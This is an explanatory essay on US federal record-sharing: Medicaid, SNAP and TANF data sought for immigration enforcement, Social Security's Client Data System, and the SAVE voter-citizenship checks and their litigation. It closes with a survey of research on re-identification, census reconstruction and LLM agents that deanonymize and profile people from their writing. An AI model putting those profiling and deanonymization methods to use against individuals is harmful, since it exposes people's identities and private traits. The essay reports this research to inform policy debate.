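The federal government has also sought records that states collect when people apply for benefits, often citing fraud as the reason. Fraud is a serious concern, because someone could claim the same benefit in two states without either state noticing. But immigration officers can use the same addresses that help detect duplicate claims to find people, so states have asked courts to limit what federal agencies may collect and with whom they may share it.

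The government has won limited access to Medicaid records. In December 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the Department of Health and Human Services could give ICE basic details, such as addresses and birth dates, of patients who were in the country unlawfully. He did not let it share medical information or the records of citizens and permanent residents from the states that had sued. The next month, Medicaid officials sent ICE a file that went beyond those limits and ended up with Palantir. The states then asked the court to enforce its order, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Opposess Trump Administration’s Plan* (2026).

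States have had more success in protecting food aid records. In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture, relying on Trump's order, demanded data on everyone who had applied for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) since 2020. States that refused risked losing federal funds. The Illinois Attorney General says the states that sued have since won two court orders blocking such demands. Applicants elsewhere have to rely on their own state to object, so whether a federal agency receives their records may depend on where they live.

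A newer dispute concerns the cash assistance program Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gives states, Washington, D.C., and tribal governments more than $16 billion in grants to help low-income families. In 2026 the federal agency that runs TANF moved ahead with a rule allowing it to disclose recipients' Social Security numbers, immigration status and other details. More than 20 states and Washington, D.C., sued on August 3, saying the information could go to other parts of the government or possibly to private organizations. The agency declined to comment, according to ABC News' *States sue to block feds from sharing personal data of millions* (2026).

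Announcing a new routine use is a broader method than sending ICE a list of names, because the agency can repeat the disclosure for as long as the notice stands and no court blocks it. The administration has said it suspects fraud in the program, but a government lawyer acknowledged in a related case that an attempt to withhold money from several states was largely a response to news reports. Suspicion of that kind may justify an audit, but it is weak support for sending every family's details to other agencies.

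A group of nonprofits has asked a judge in Brooklyn to stop the department from sharing the same information with Homeland Security and other agencies. Law360's *Nonprofits Urge Court To Block HHS From Sharing Aid Data* reports that they say the plan has "no statutory authority whatsoever". When the Illinois Attorney General listed the states' privacy cases on December 1, 2026, he cited court orders on Medicaid and food aid but only a lawsuit on cash assistance, which suggests the states had not yet won a ruling against the rule.

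### One record for everyone with a Social Security number

The largest new routine use comes from the Social Security Administration. On October 30, 2026, it announced the Client Data System, which covers everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. The system brings together details that Social Security already keeps in several systems, and Gibson stresses that it doesn't pool data from other agencies.

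The resulting record may include a person's earnings for each year, place of birth, parents' names, citizenship, phone number and benefit payments. It can list every marriage, with the spouse's Social Security number and the reason the marriage ended. It can also include "high-risk" warnings and the remarks that staff enter after a phone call. The agency gives these as examples, so the record could contain more.

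The agency has good reasons for building the system. Staff who answer the phone would have "one main location to view information concerning the customer", and details would be less likely to differ between systems. The agency also expects to handle claims faster and plan its staffing better. Much of the separation the system removes looks accidental, since the agency collected all the data to run its own programs.

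Routine Use 17 lets Homeland Security request records from the system "to identify and locate aliens in the United States". It rests on section 290(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which requires agencies to give immigration officials information about the identity and location of noncitizens on request. On that view, the agency holding the records is only announcing how it will carry out a duty that Congress imposed decades ago.

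The attorneys general of 22 states and Washington, D.C., objected on November 30. They wrote that Homeland Security could use anyone's data, "even if that person has never interacted with the immigration system". They asked the agency to withdraw Routine Use 17 or limit it to disclosing the identity and location of a specific noncitizen when the U.S. attorney general or the Homeland Security secretary requests them. They also asked it to limit disclosures under four other routine uses to the data recipients need.

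Their narrower proposal is a good one because it stays close to the text of section 290(b). An officer with the nephew's name could still ask where he lives, but could not ask for the records of everyone born in the Philippines and search them for people to deport. Such a search would expose the nurse and many other citizens. The officer would also have no right to her earnings or the notes from her phone calls, which would not show where her nephew is unless she had mentioned him.

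Without section 290(b), the routine use would be hard to defend under *Britt*, for the same reason that Medicare probably could not give ICE a patient's address. The attorneys general argue that these disclosures exceed the agency's authority even with the section. A court would have to decide how much information "identity and location" covers, and whether the law permits a search of everyone's records or only requests about particular people.

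With this route, the public at least learns what the government plans before it happens. Nobody outside the Social Security Administration had a chance to comment before DOGE's staff opened its systems, but the notice for the Client Data System gave the public 30 days. That notice drew only 28 comments, although the system covers nearly the whole country.

The new routine uses were due to take effect at the end of November 2026. But publishing a notice doesn't make a disclosure lawful. In June, *Memorandum Opinion* (Sooknanan, 2026) set aside two such notices and the expanded SAVE system they had authorized. One of the notices had allowed disclosures from Social Security's central file.

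## SAVE: how one merged system worked and what the courts decided

Judge Sooknanan's ruling concerned SAVE, the best-documented merger of federal records since 2025. The lawsuit gave her more than 1,500 pages of Homeland Security documents, which show how a person's data moves through the system. SAVE matches records automatically by fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning or make predictions. Many of its mistakes come from out-of-date records that agencies now use for a new purpose, and an AI tool using the same records would start with the same mistakes.

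### The changes of 2025

Congress ordered the immigration service to create SAVE in 1986 so that agencies could check the status of noncitizens applying for benefits. States have also used it since 2005 to check voters. For most of that time, a clerk generally had to enter an immigration number, such as the one on a green card, and could look up only one person at a time. SAVE usually couldn't confirm the citizenship of someone born in the United States, because Homeland Security had no file on them.

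In late 2024 several states sued the department in Florida, arguing that these limits kept it from meeting its legal duty to answer their questions about citizenship. In March 2025 Trump ordered the department to give election officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration to open its records for the same purpose. The two agencies signed an agreement on May 15 and launched the expanded system a week later. It differed from the old one in three ways:

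- It covered citizens born in the United States.
- It searched Social Security's master file, using all or part of a person's Social Security number.
- It accepted a file listing many people at once.

The changes depended on one another. Election offices rarely have immigration numbers, but they often have the last four digits of a Social Security number, so the link to Social Security let a state check its whole voter roll. According to Judge Gregory Katsas's dissent in the D.C. Circuit case *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), SAVE processed about 25 million queries of all kinds in fiscal year 2024 and 200 million the next year.

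### One voter, from spreadsheet to response

Suppose the retired nurse has a younger sister in Ohio who arrived on a work visa in 2001, got a Social Security number that year and became a citizen in 2012. She still works and has never claimed a Social Security benefit. A state official who wants to check the voter roll downloads a spreadsheet from SAVE and fills in each voter's name, birth date, Social Security number and the reason for the check. For the sister, he has only the last four digits of her Social Security number.

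When he uploads the file, SAVE automatically sends her details to Social Security, whose computers search for her in the master file. They report separately whether her number, name and birth date match. Because the official supplied only four digits, Social Security also gives Homeland Security the other five. The reply includes her country of birth, whether she has died and, if Social Security has it, her immigration number. It also includes a citizenship code, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia listed in its ruling:

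| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | U.S. citizen |
| B | Legal noncitizen who may work |
| C | Legal noncitizen who may not work |
| D | Other |
| E | Foreign student with restricted permission to work |
| F | Conditionally legalized noncitizen |
| Blank | No citizenship code on file |

If the code were A, SAVE would report that the sister was a citizen and the check would end. But Social Security recorded a B for her in 2001 and never changed it. If Social Security's record includes her immigration number, SAVE searches other federal systems and staff can review the results by hand, so they would probably find that she had naturalized. If nobody has the number, the automated search stops and the official gets a message to resubmit the case with it. He probably can't, so he has to ask the sister to prove she is a citizen.

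That message does not identify her as a noncitizen. Homeland Security's model agreement directs officials to contact the voter unless the response confirms citizenship. Texas gave voters 30 days to send proof and canceled the registrations of some who didn't. The letter is a safeguard, much like the notice that the matching rules require before an agency cuts a benefit. But the voter has to correct the government's record, and the letter fails if she has moved or mistakes it for a scam.

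Homeland Security keeps a case record on each person for ten years. A state that checks its whole voter roll therefore gives the department a file on everyone on it, including the great majority whose citizenship nobody doubts.

### Why SAVE misreads naturalized citizens

Social Security records citizenship to decide who may work and who qualifies for its benefits. People who naturalize don't have to tell the agency until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. The nurse's record is probably current, because she had to apply for her pension. Her sister's record has been wrong since 2012, and she has had no reason to correct it. Another naturalized citizen, a member of the League of Women Voters in Virginia, tried to update hers before the November 2025 elections but couldn't.

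Social Security warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programs but might not be current when used for other purposes. Homeland Security wrote in internal reviews that inaccurate data could cause "incomplete or false results". It still ran SAVE on the assumption that Social Security's data were right.

Better record linkage would not solve this, because SAVE can match a person's number, name and birth date correctly and still give the wrong answer about their citizenship. A more current source might help. Democracy Docket, a news site that covers voting lawsuits, has reported that the administration will use passport data in its citizenship checks. That data would confirm the citizenship of many naturalized citizens, but using it would mean merging more records into the system to reduce its errors.

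### How many voters SAVE flagged

Between January 2025 and April 2026, states ran more than 60 million voter records through SAVE. It flagged about 21,000 people as possible noncitizens, or roughly 1 in 2,900.

In Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship. Texas did not dispute the figure in court. Some of the others may also be citizens who had never had to show proof. One county can't establish a national rate, but later evidence is similar. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5 are* (2026) describes an examination, published on December 7, that found 22 percent of flagged people were citizens. If that share held for all 21,000, about 4,600 would be citizens.

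The government can fairly reply that more than 99.9 percent of the records the system checked raised no questions. Both figures can be true because noncitizens on voter rolls are rare, so even a small error rate produces many false flags for each correct one. A flag is a reason to look further, but it is poor evidence for removing someone from the roll or announcing how many noncitizens have voted. Singh (2026) warns about such announcements in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*. Individuals can also face more than a lost registration. Texas said in October 2025 that it would refer people to its attorney general for investigation if they had voted and it deemed them noncitizens under SAVE.

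In July 2026, some state officials also reported faulty data in the system, according to ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026).

### The June 2026 ruling

The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. In November Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend the system during the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm. The plaintiffs later gave her evidence from Texas, which had announced in October that it had finished checking its voters. Four naturalized citizens swore that the state had questioned their citizenship because of SAVE, and two of them were still off the rolls when they made their statements.

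The government responded that Texas, not SAVE, had caused any harm. In its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026), it stressed that the agency using SAVE decides who is eligible. That accurately describes the system, but states check their rolls to act on the results, and Judge Sooknanan held that Homeland Security was responsible for how states would predictably act on a wrong result.

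On June 22, 2026, she set aside the expanded system and the notices describing it. She found that connecting Social Security's records to SAVE broke the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule for numbers and records held under laws enacted since October 1990. The government argued only that the plaintiffs could not sue over that rule and that other laws permitted the sharing. It did not argue that the disclosures complied with the rule, so she treated that point as conceded.

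She also found two kinds of Privacy Act violation. One was the disclosure. Social Security had collected the data to establish who could work and receive benefits, and she saw no meaningful connection between that purpose and checking voters. The government argued that Social Security had issued the numbers rather than "collected" them. She replied that a number becomes part of a record once the agency attaches it to someone's name and details.

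The other violation was the late notice. SAVE began using the new data in May 2025, but Homeland Security didn't publish a notice until October 31, and Social Security didn't publish one until November 12. Homeland Security's notice made the expanded system effective immediately, before anyone could comment. The department's own privacy reviews, from July and September, had described the changes as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. Those reviews are the strongest evidence that the agencies didn't simply misread an unclear law.

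Finally, she held that the change was arbitrary, meaning that the agencies had not reasoned about it as the law requires. Without public comments, the agencies had never considered people who hadn't updated an old citizenship code because they didn't know it could affect their vote.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia left several claims undecided, including the constitutional claims, a claim under an older confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act, and the claim that some uses of SAVE needed a computer matching agreement. Judge Sooknanan also did not rest her decision on the Privacy Act's accuracy rules, although she wrote in a footnote that the agencies had evidently broken them.

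James Percival, Homeland Security's general counsel, dismissed the ruling as an effort by the left to stop the government "from solving problems they insist do not exist", according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Two courts, opposite orders

Homeland Security switched off the new features after the ruling, breaking an agreement with other states. In November 2025, while the League's case was under way, the department had settled the older Florida lawsuit by agreeing to provide searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. On July 7, 2026, the Florida judge ordered it to restore both features for the four states that had sued, including Ohio, so the sister's roll could again be checked in a way that a judge in Washington had declared unlawful.

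The League appealed that order. The department had partly caused the conflict by promising the states a system it was already defending in court. The Florida judge had not ruled on the League's claims, though he wrote that approving the settlement implied that the changes were lawful.

On September 4 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against a stay, which would have suspended Judge Sooknanan's ruling during the appeal. It did so mainly on procedural grounds, because the government was relying on arguments about the Social Security Act that it had first made after losing. Judge Sooknanan had invited the government to raise them in a further motion to her, but it went straight to the appeals court.

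The majority considered those arguments anyway. The government said the 1990 rule didn't apply because Social Security had issued numbers since the 1930s and collected citizenship data since the 1970s. The majority replied that one person's record can contain dozens of later entries, and that the government hadn't shown which entry SAVE used or which law it came under. The government also said SAVE disclosed only whether someone was a citizen or had died. But when a state supplies four digits of a Social Security number, Social Security sends Homeland Security all nine, and the majority thought that was clearly a disclosure.

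In dissent, Katsas made the good historical point that Congress passed the 1990 rule alongside provisions that let other agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture, begin collecting Social Security numbers. Congress may have been protecting those new collections rather than Social Security's own files, which the older confidentiality rule covers. His Privacy Act argument is less convincing. He reasoned that checking voters is compatible with Social Security's original purpose because both establish what a person is eligible for, but almost any government check on a person would meet a test that broad.

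He also argued that the late notices could not justify blocking the system permanently, because the public had since had 30 days to comment. On this view, an agency can start a program without announcing it, publish a notice when someone sues, and keep the program. The law may allow that, but it would make the right to comment in advance much less useful.

### How the Supreme Court read section 1373

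When the government went to the Supreme Court, it gave more weight to section 1373 of the immigration code, part of a 1996 law. In the appeals court, it had used section 1373 only as a fallback argument against the Social Security Act claim, but in the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS v League of Women Voters Stay Application* (2026), it made this its first argument after standing. In the trial court, Texas' *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026) had similarly described the suit as an attack on "the very information-sharing" that section 1373 compels. It also argued that states need SAVE to keep their voter lists accurate, as federal law requires.

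On September 25, 2026, the Court granted the stay by six votes to three. The unsigned opinion in the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) reasons in these steps:

1. Section 1373(a) provides that, whatever any other law provides, no government body or official may restrict another from sending citizenship or immigration information to Homeland Security or receiving it from the department. Section 1373(b) gives similar protection to requests for immigration information.
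2. By forbidding interference with these exchanges, Congress necessarily authorized Homeland Security to request and receive the information.
3. Otherwise officials would be trapped. Sharing a record could break the Privacy Act or the Social Security Act, while withholding it would break section 1373.
4. Congress is unlikely to have wanted that, so section 1373 probably overrides the confidentiality rules in other laws.
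5. Section 1373(c) requires Homeland Security to answer state and local questions about anyone's citizenship, which suggests that Congress expected a system like the expanded SAVE.

The Court concluded that the government would probably win on all three of the claims that Judge Sooknanan had decided.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, disputed the link between the first step and the rest. Section 1373 limits what officials and agencies may do, but she argued that when the Privacy Act forbids a disclosure, the restriction comes from the Act, not from the official who obeys it. On her reading, a person can follow both laws at once, so the conflict in the third step does not arise. The majority called this distinction "illusory" because a law can stop a disclosure only when some official invokes it.

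Judge Sooknanan had given further reasons for the narrower reading. In 1999 the Justice Department itself concluded that section 1373(a) did not clearly authorize officials to disclose census information that another federal law kept confidential. The 1996 law also created a temporary program for checking whether people may work, which let Social Security compare names and numbers but confirm only whether they were valid. Congress would have had little reason to write those limits if another part of the same law already let Social Security send its records to immigration officials regardless of any other rule.

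The majority's best evidence is the opening phrase of section 1373, which expressly overrides other federal laws, so it must override something. On Jackson's reading, it would still override a law that merely lets an official choose to withhold information, but that is a narrow effect for such broad wording. The majority's second step is weaker, because a law that stops a mayor from forbidding the police to call immigration officers doesn't obviously authorize two federal agencies to connect their databases. The work-verification program shows that Congress could be precise when it wanted to permit such a connection.

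Much depends on how far the Court takes this reading. Section 1373 covers information about citizenship or immigration status, so it should not give access to the nurse's psychiatric bills or earnings. A home address isn't citizenship information either, so the reading gives immigration officers no clear way around the tax code. Census answers about citizenship are at greater risk. If section 1373 overrides the Privacy Act, the government could argue that it also overrides Title 13's promise of confidentiality, an argument the Justice Department declined to accept in 1999.

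### What the stay settles

The stay lets Homeland Security run the expanded system while the appeal continues and, for now, removes the conflict with the Florida order. The Court considered only whether the government was likely to win and who would suffer more in the meantime, so it didn't decide whether the system is lawful. It ruled within three weeks of receiving the application.

On the second question, the majority found that the government would suffer irreparable harm without the program it considered best for answering states' questions. Jackson thought the majority had weighed only one side. She believed that burdening or disenfranchising "even a few lawful voters" outweighed any harm to the government, Stella reports in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*.

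The D.C. Circuit could still uphold Judge Sooknanan's ruling after a full hearing, but its judges will find it hard to ignore six justices' opinion of section 1373. In the dispute over DOGE's access to Social Security records, six Fourth Circuit judges thought they were bound by an interim order that contained much less reasoning.

The Court did accept that at least one League member probably had standing. She is a naturalized citizen in Louisiana whose Social Security record still lists her as a noncitizen, and having to prove her citizenship again would be enough of an injury for her to sue. Other citizens in her position should therefore be able to bring their own cases, even if no state has yet removed them from a voter roll.

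The accuracy claims may now be the plaintiffs' most useful remaining claims. A duty to check a citizenship code before acting on it doesn't forbid anyone to share the code, so section 1373 might not override it. The government could reply that any such duty restricts sharing "in any way", the phrase Congress used. The plaintiffs would find the same reply harder to answer on the claim about matching agreements, because an agency without an agreement can't supply its records at all.

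### Citizenship lists and state voter rolls

States use SAVE to check people they select. In March 2026 Trump went further with an order under which Homeland Security and Social Security would compile lists of citizens, and the delivery of mail ballots would depend on official lists, according to The Emancipator (2026).

With SAVE, the sister comes under suspicion if a search turns up her old code. A list of this kind would instead cause her trouble if the government left her off, and she might not find out until she tried to vote. Compiling a list for each state would also require the government to know where every adult citizen lives, and neither agency's citizenship records were designed for that.

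Twenty-three states and Washington, D.C., sued in Massachusetts, where Judge Indira Talwani barred the government from enforcing the order through the midterm elections. The appeals court refused to pause her injunction in late July, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026), but the Supreme Court granted a stay on August 24. Campaign Legal Center's *SCOTUS Order Granting Stay of States' Injunction* (2026) explains that the Court thought the injunction premature because the agencies had not yet issued final rules when Talwani granted it. The Court did not decide whether the order was lawful, and Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that the government had not even defended the order's lawfulness before the Court.

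The stay didn't remove every legal obstacle, because Talwani had issued a separate nationwide injunction on August 11 in a case brought by the League of Women Voters of Massachusetts. The Postal Service published its final rule on August 21, and the League said the injunction still blocked it, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (2026) reports.

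The Justice Department has also demanded complete voter rolls from states, including details that states normally redact, and has sued some that refused. It has a plausible reason, because federal law requires states to keep accurate rolls and the department enforces that law. But if the department held the rolls, it could check them against other records without waiting for a state to ask.

In *United States v. Weber* (2026), a federal judge in California dismissed the Justice Department's suit for the state's voter list. He relied partly on the Privacy Act, writing that Americans deserve to know how the government will use records before it collects them. New Jersey Globe's *Supreme Court lets Trump advance mail-ballot restrictions over Jackson’s dissent* reported that, under the order on mail voting, the Postal Service could refuse to deliver mail ballots in states, such as New Jersey,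 that had not given the department their unredacted lists. Such a state would have to choose between protecting its voters' privacy and letting them vote by mail.

### After the stay

Percival called the decision on SAVE "a victory for election integrity" in *DHS Applauds Supreme Court Ruling Allowing Voter Citizenship Verification* (2026). The decision came too late to change much before the midterms, which were less than six weeks away, because federal law forbids states to remove voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found that the wider search for noncitizen voters had not led to purges large enough to meaningfully affect the results.

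That restriction ended with the election on November 3, 2026. There is no regular federal election in 2027, so for most of that year a state can check its entire roll and remove people in bulk, if the stay remains in force. Nobody has to tell the sister that her Social Security record is wrong, but she can protect herself by updating it before Ohio runs its next check.

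## What AI can infer from joined records

SAVE reports a citizenship status that some agency has already written down. AI tools that work on joined records can also produce facts that no agency ever recorded. This creates three separate risks:

- Re-identification means attaching a name to a record from which someone removed the direct identifiers. A research file might describe a retired nurse in Ohio who was born in the Philippines and sees a psychiatrist, and an official might work out who she is.
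- Inference means deriving a fact about a person that no single record states. An official might conclude from the nurse's medical bills, driving record and earnings that she has a drinking problem.
- Prediction means estimating what a person will do or what will happen to them, such as whether the nurse will fall behind on her taxes next year.

Researchers have shown that re-identification often works, and language models are good at inferring some traits. The evidence for prediction is much weaker, even when researchers have records on a whole country.

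### How evidence from different agencies adds up

Suppose 2 percent of people have a drinking problem that isn't in any record. Liver tests on someone's Medicare bills are weak evidence of one, because people have such tests for many reasons. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by dividing the share of people with the trait who have a certain record entry by the share of people without the trait who have it. If 50 percent of people with a drinking problem and 5 percent of other people have had liver tests, the ratio is 10.

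Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Multiplying by 10 gives 0.2, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, about 17 percent. With illustrative ratios for two more entries, the calculation continues like this:

| Entry | Agency | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterward | Probability afterward |
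|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.02 | 2% |
| Liver tests | Medicare | 10 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Suspended license | Department of Transportation | 8 | 1.63 | 62% |
| Gap in earnings | Social Security | 5 | 8.16 | 89% |

Each agency's record is weak evidence by itself. The Medicare entry gives a probability of 17 percent, the license 14 percent and the earnings gap 9 percent. An official who can see all three strongly suspects something the person never told anyone.

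The calculation assumes that the entries are independent, as record-linking software also does when it adds up its weights. But a suspended license can cause people to lose their jobs whether or not they drink. Suppose that, among people who have the first two entries, an earnings gap appears for 60 percent of those with a drinking problem and 50 percent of those without one. The likelihood ratio for the gap is then only 1.2, and the probability rises from 62 percent to 66 percent. Software that ignored the connection between the suspension and the earnings gap would calculate 89 percent.

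Consolidation can make this worse, because agencies that exchange data end up with copies of each other's entries. If one agency got a fact from another, the second copy is not further evidence that the fact is true, but poorly designed software would count it twice.

Even a correct figure of 89 percent means that about one in nine people with all three entries doesn't have a drinking problem.

### Identifying people from a few details

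In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues call this result seminal in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). So few details are enough because there are about 58,000 possible combinations of gender and birth date over 80 years. If a ZIP code has 10,000 residents and their birth dates are spread evenly, roughly 84 percent of them share their combination with nobody else there.

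Lermen and colleagues also cite a finding that, in mobile phone datasets, knowing where people were at four different times was enough to single out 95 percent of them. In 2019 Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset.

Being unique in a file doesn't reveal a person's name, however. To identify the nurse in a nameless hospital file, someone needs another file that lists her name with the same details. Social Security's records supply names and birth dates, and tax records supply addresses. Joined, they would work very well for identifying people in almost any nameless file about Americans, including files that the government released or bought on the understanding that they identified nobody.

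### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The Census Bureau tested this danger on its own publications. After the 2010 census it released more than 150 billion statistics, many of them about single blocks. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) turned the tables back into individual records, which showed that the Bureau was wrong to assume that tables of totals were safer than such records.

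One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. Separate tables showed that the resident was White, a man aged 25 to 29, and not Hispanic. No table contained the whole description, but anyone could assemble it by hand.

Solving larger blocks takes a computer. The researchers treated each published number as an equation about the people on the block, then had software search for a set of people that satisfied all the equations. For a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of 16 people fit, and it included just one man in his late sixties. Someone who knew his name, address and age could therefore learn the race and ethnicity on his census record with certainty.

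Abowd and colleagues used only 34 of the 180 sets of tables. They proved that only one solution was possible for 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Each reconstructed record gave a person's block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. The records matched the file the bureau had used to make its tables. In that file, the bureau had already swapped some households between places to protect them.

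The researchers then linked the reconstructed records to files containing names. They were most interested in people who were the only ones of their sex and age group on the block and whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbors, so that a guess based on the neighbors would be wrong. In the blocks with only one solution, an attacker could infer the census answers of 3.4 million of these people with 95 percent accuracy.

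In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) disputed an earlier claim that the bureau could re-identify 179 million people. He argued that the tables allowed a practically infinite number of reconstructions, each of which would attach different identities to the records. His objection was a good one, because a set of records can fit the tables without being the right set. Abowd and colleagues answered it for the 97 million by calculating that any two solutions must be identical. The objection still has some force for the remaining blocks, although at most about 20 percent of all records in the country could differ between two solutions.

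An attacker's success also depends on the quality of the file that supplies the names. The researchers tried commercial data from around 2010, but only 37 percent of those records agreed with the census on the person, block, sex and age group. Federal agencies could build a much more accurate file by joining their own records. The law bars the Census Bureau from giving them anyone's answers, but they can still download the published tables. For the 2020 census, the bureau protected its tables with differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to statistics.

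### Unmasking people from their writing

The census attack needed data arranged in columns, but language models can do something similar with ordinary writing. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They described each user based on their posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify the person. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 67 percent of the users, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

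The same researchers also built a system for matching two large sets of profiles. A language model first summarizes what each person's posts reveal, such as their job and interests. The system searches for similar profiles, and a model then reasons about the best candidates and outputs a confidence level. When the researchers set the system so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it linked 45 percent of the Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. An older method, designed for structured data, linked 0.1 percent. Without the reasoning step, the new system linked 4.4 percent.

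These results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and their posts may contain more clues than the posts of someone trying to stay anonymous. On a harder task, matching the accounts of people who discussed films in different parts of Reddit, the system found only 2.8 percent of the true matches at the same level of accuracy.

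But a federal agency could have advantages that the researchers lacked. If it received an unsigned complaint about one of its own officials, it could compare the complaint with thousands of signed letters, emails and case notes. A skilled investigator could always have done this for one letter. Lermen and colleagues stress that language models mainly reduce the cost. Lower costs also weakened practical obscurity when agencies began using computers.

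### Inferring what nobody wrote down

The same clues that identify a writer can reveal their traits. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting to make a hook turn while commuting, mentions the price of something in size 34d, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer that the blogger is a woman aged 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne, although she stated none of this.

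An AI can infer other facts only by combining several sources. In another of their examples, a student hides their name but posts about having a first paper accepted at a conference and about good food near campus. The site displays the student's city, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of its papers with their authors and universities, so an AI agent can work out the student's name.

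Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts with a person's name and affiliation and searches public sources. It produced profiles with over 90 percent factual accuracy in less than 10 minutes, for under $3 each. Those profiles include facts the agent found online, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how often its inferences were right.

Tests of inference have also had strong results. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) combined clues from many ordinary posts to infer traits such as age, income and occupation. It was right 86.7 percent of the time on a benchmark covering eight traits and 84.6 percent on another dataset. It was no more accurate than the best existing systems, but it could cite the posts behind more than 98 percent of its conclusions. A similar feature in a government system would let the nurse see which records had led to an inference about her, though the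 inference could still be wrong, because a model can cite a real record and misread what it implies.

Models can learn about people without reading anything they wrote. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that ordinary language models could infer a person's private attributes from the advertisements they had been shown, because advertisers had chosen those ads to suit the person. Government records could also reveal things about people indirectly, since an agency's decision to audit or interview someone reflects what its staff already believed about them.

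*Large language models predict cognition and education* used a language model to estimate the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from essays they wrote as children. The model did about as well as or better than genetic data or expert assessments. The study covers one generation in one country, so its results may not apply to today's children.

None of these studies used US federal records. Federal files contain much similar material, including asylum statements, doctors' notes and the remarks that Social Security staff enter after phone calls. They also contain reliable facts, such as birth dates and earnings, that a model would otherwise have to guess. But traits like age and occupation are easy to check and affect a person's writing in many ways. A model that infers those traits well may be much worse at inferring whether someone is dishonest or dangerous,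 and officials would have fewer ways to check those inferences.

### Predicting lives from national registers

Denmark has gone further than the United States in linking records for research, so it provides some of the best evidence on what AI can predict from them. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used labor and health records on about 6 million people from 2008 to 2015. They turned each person's records into a sequence of events, such as a new job, a pay rise or a diagnosis, and trained a model called life2vec on the sequences.

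The researchers first trained the model to fill in events they had hidden and to recognize whether events were in the right order, much as some language models learn from text. They then trained it to answer a particular question, such as which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the four years after the start of 2016.

Life2vec scored 0.41 on that question, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This was 11 percent better than the other models the researchers tried. It also predicted how people would answer questions about their personality, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. It did better on those questions than a simpler neural network, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four.

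Savcisens and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with detailed enough data, which is a generous description of a score of 0.41. The result shows that work and health records together contain useful information about a person's risk of dying, which could help doctors or pension planners, but it doesn't show that anyone can reliably predict a person's future from a register.

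### Why rich records often predict poorly

The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a long-running study of American children, had a more discouraging result. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including eviction, being laid off and job training. To predict a child's school grades at age 15, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information collected between birth and age 9, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best model scored 0.19, on a scale where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect.

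Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people whose recorded details are identical. If two children look the same in the data but one gets good grades and the other fails, no model can predict both correctly. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for people with those details. It arises when a model has too few cases to learn from or uses the wrong method.

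The interviews showed where some of the irreducible error came from. The father of a girl the researchers call Bella died unexpectedly after the study had collected all its information, and she then did badly at school. A boy called Charles earned much lower grades than predicted in a term when he took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered once his mother moved him back upstairs. Another girl, Lola, did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor had helped her get ready for school when she was young.

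Joining records can reduce irreducible error by adding details about each person, but it can also increase the other kind of error. Each added detail makes a person's combination of details rarer, so a model needs more cases to learn what that combination predicts. A merged federal database would have far more cases than the 2,121 in the Challenge, so a supporter could reasonably argue that a model trained on it would predict better.

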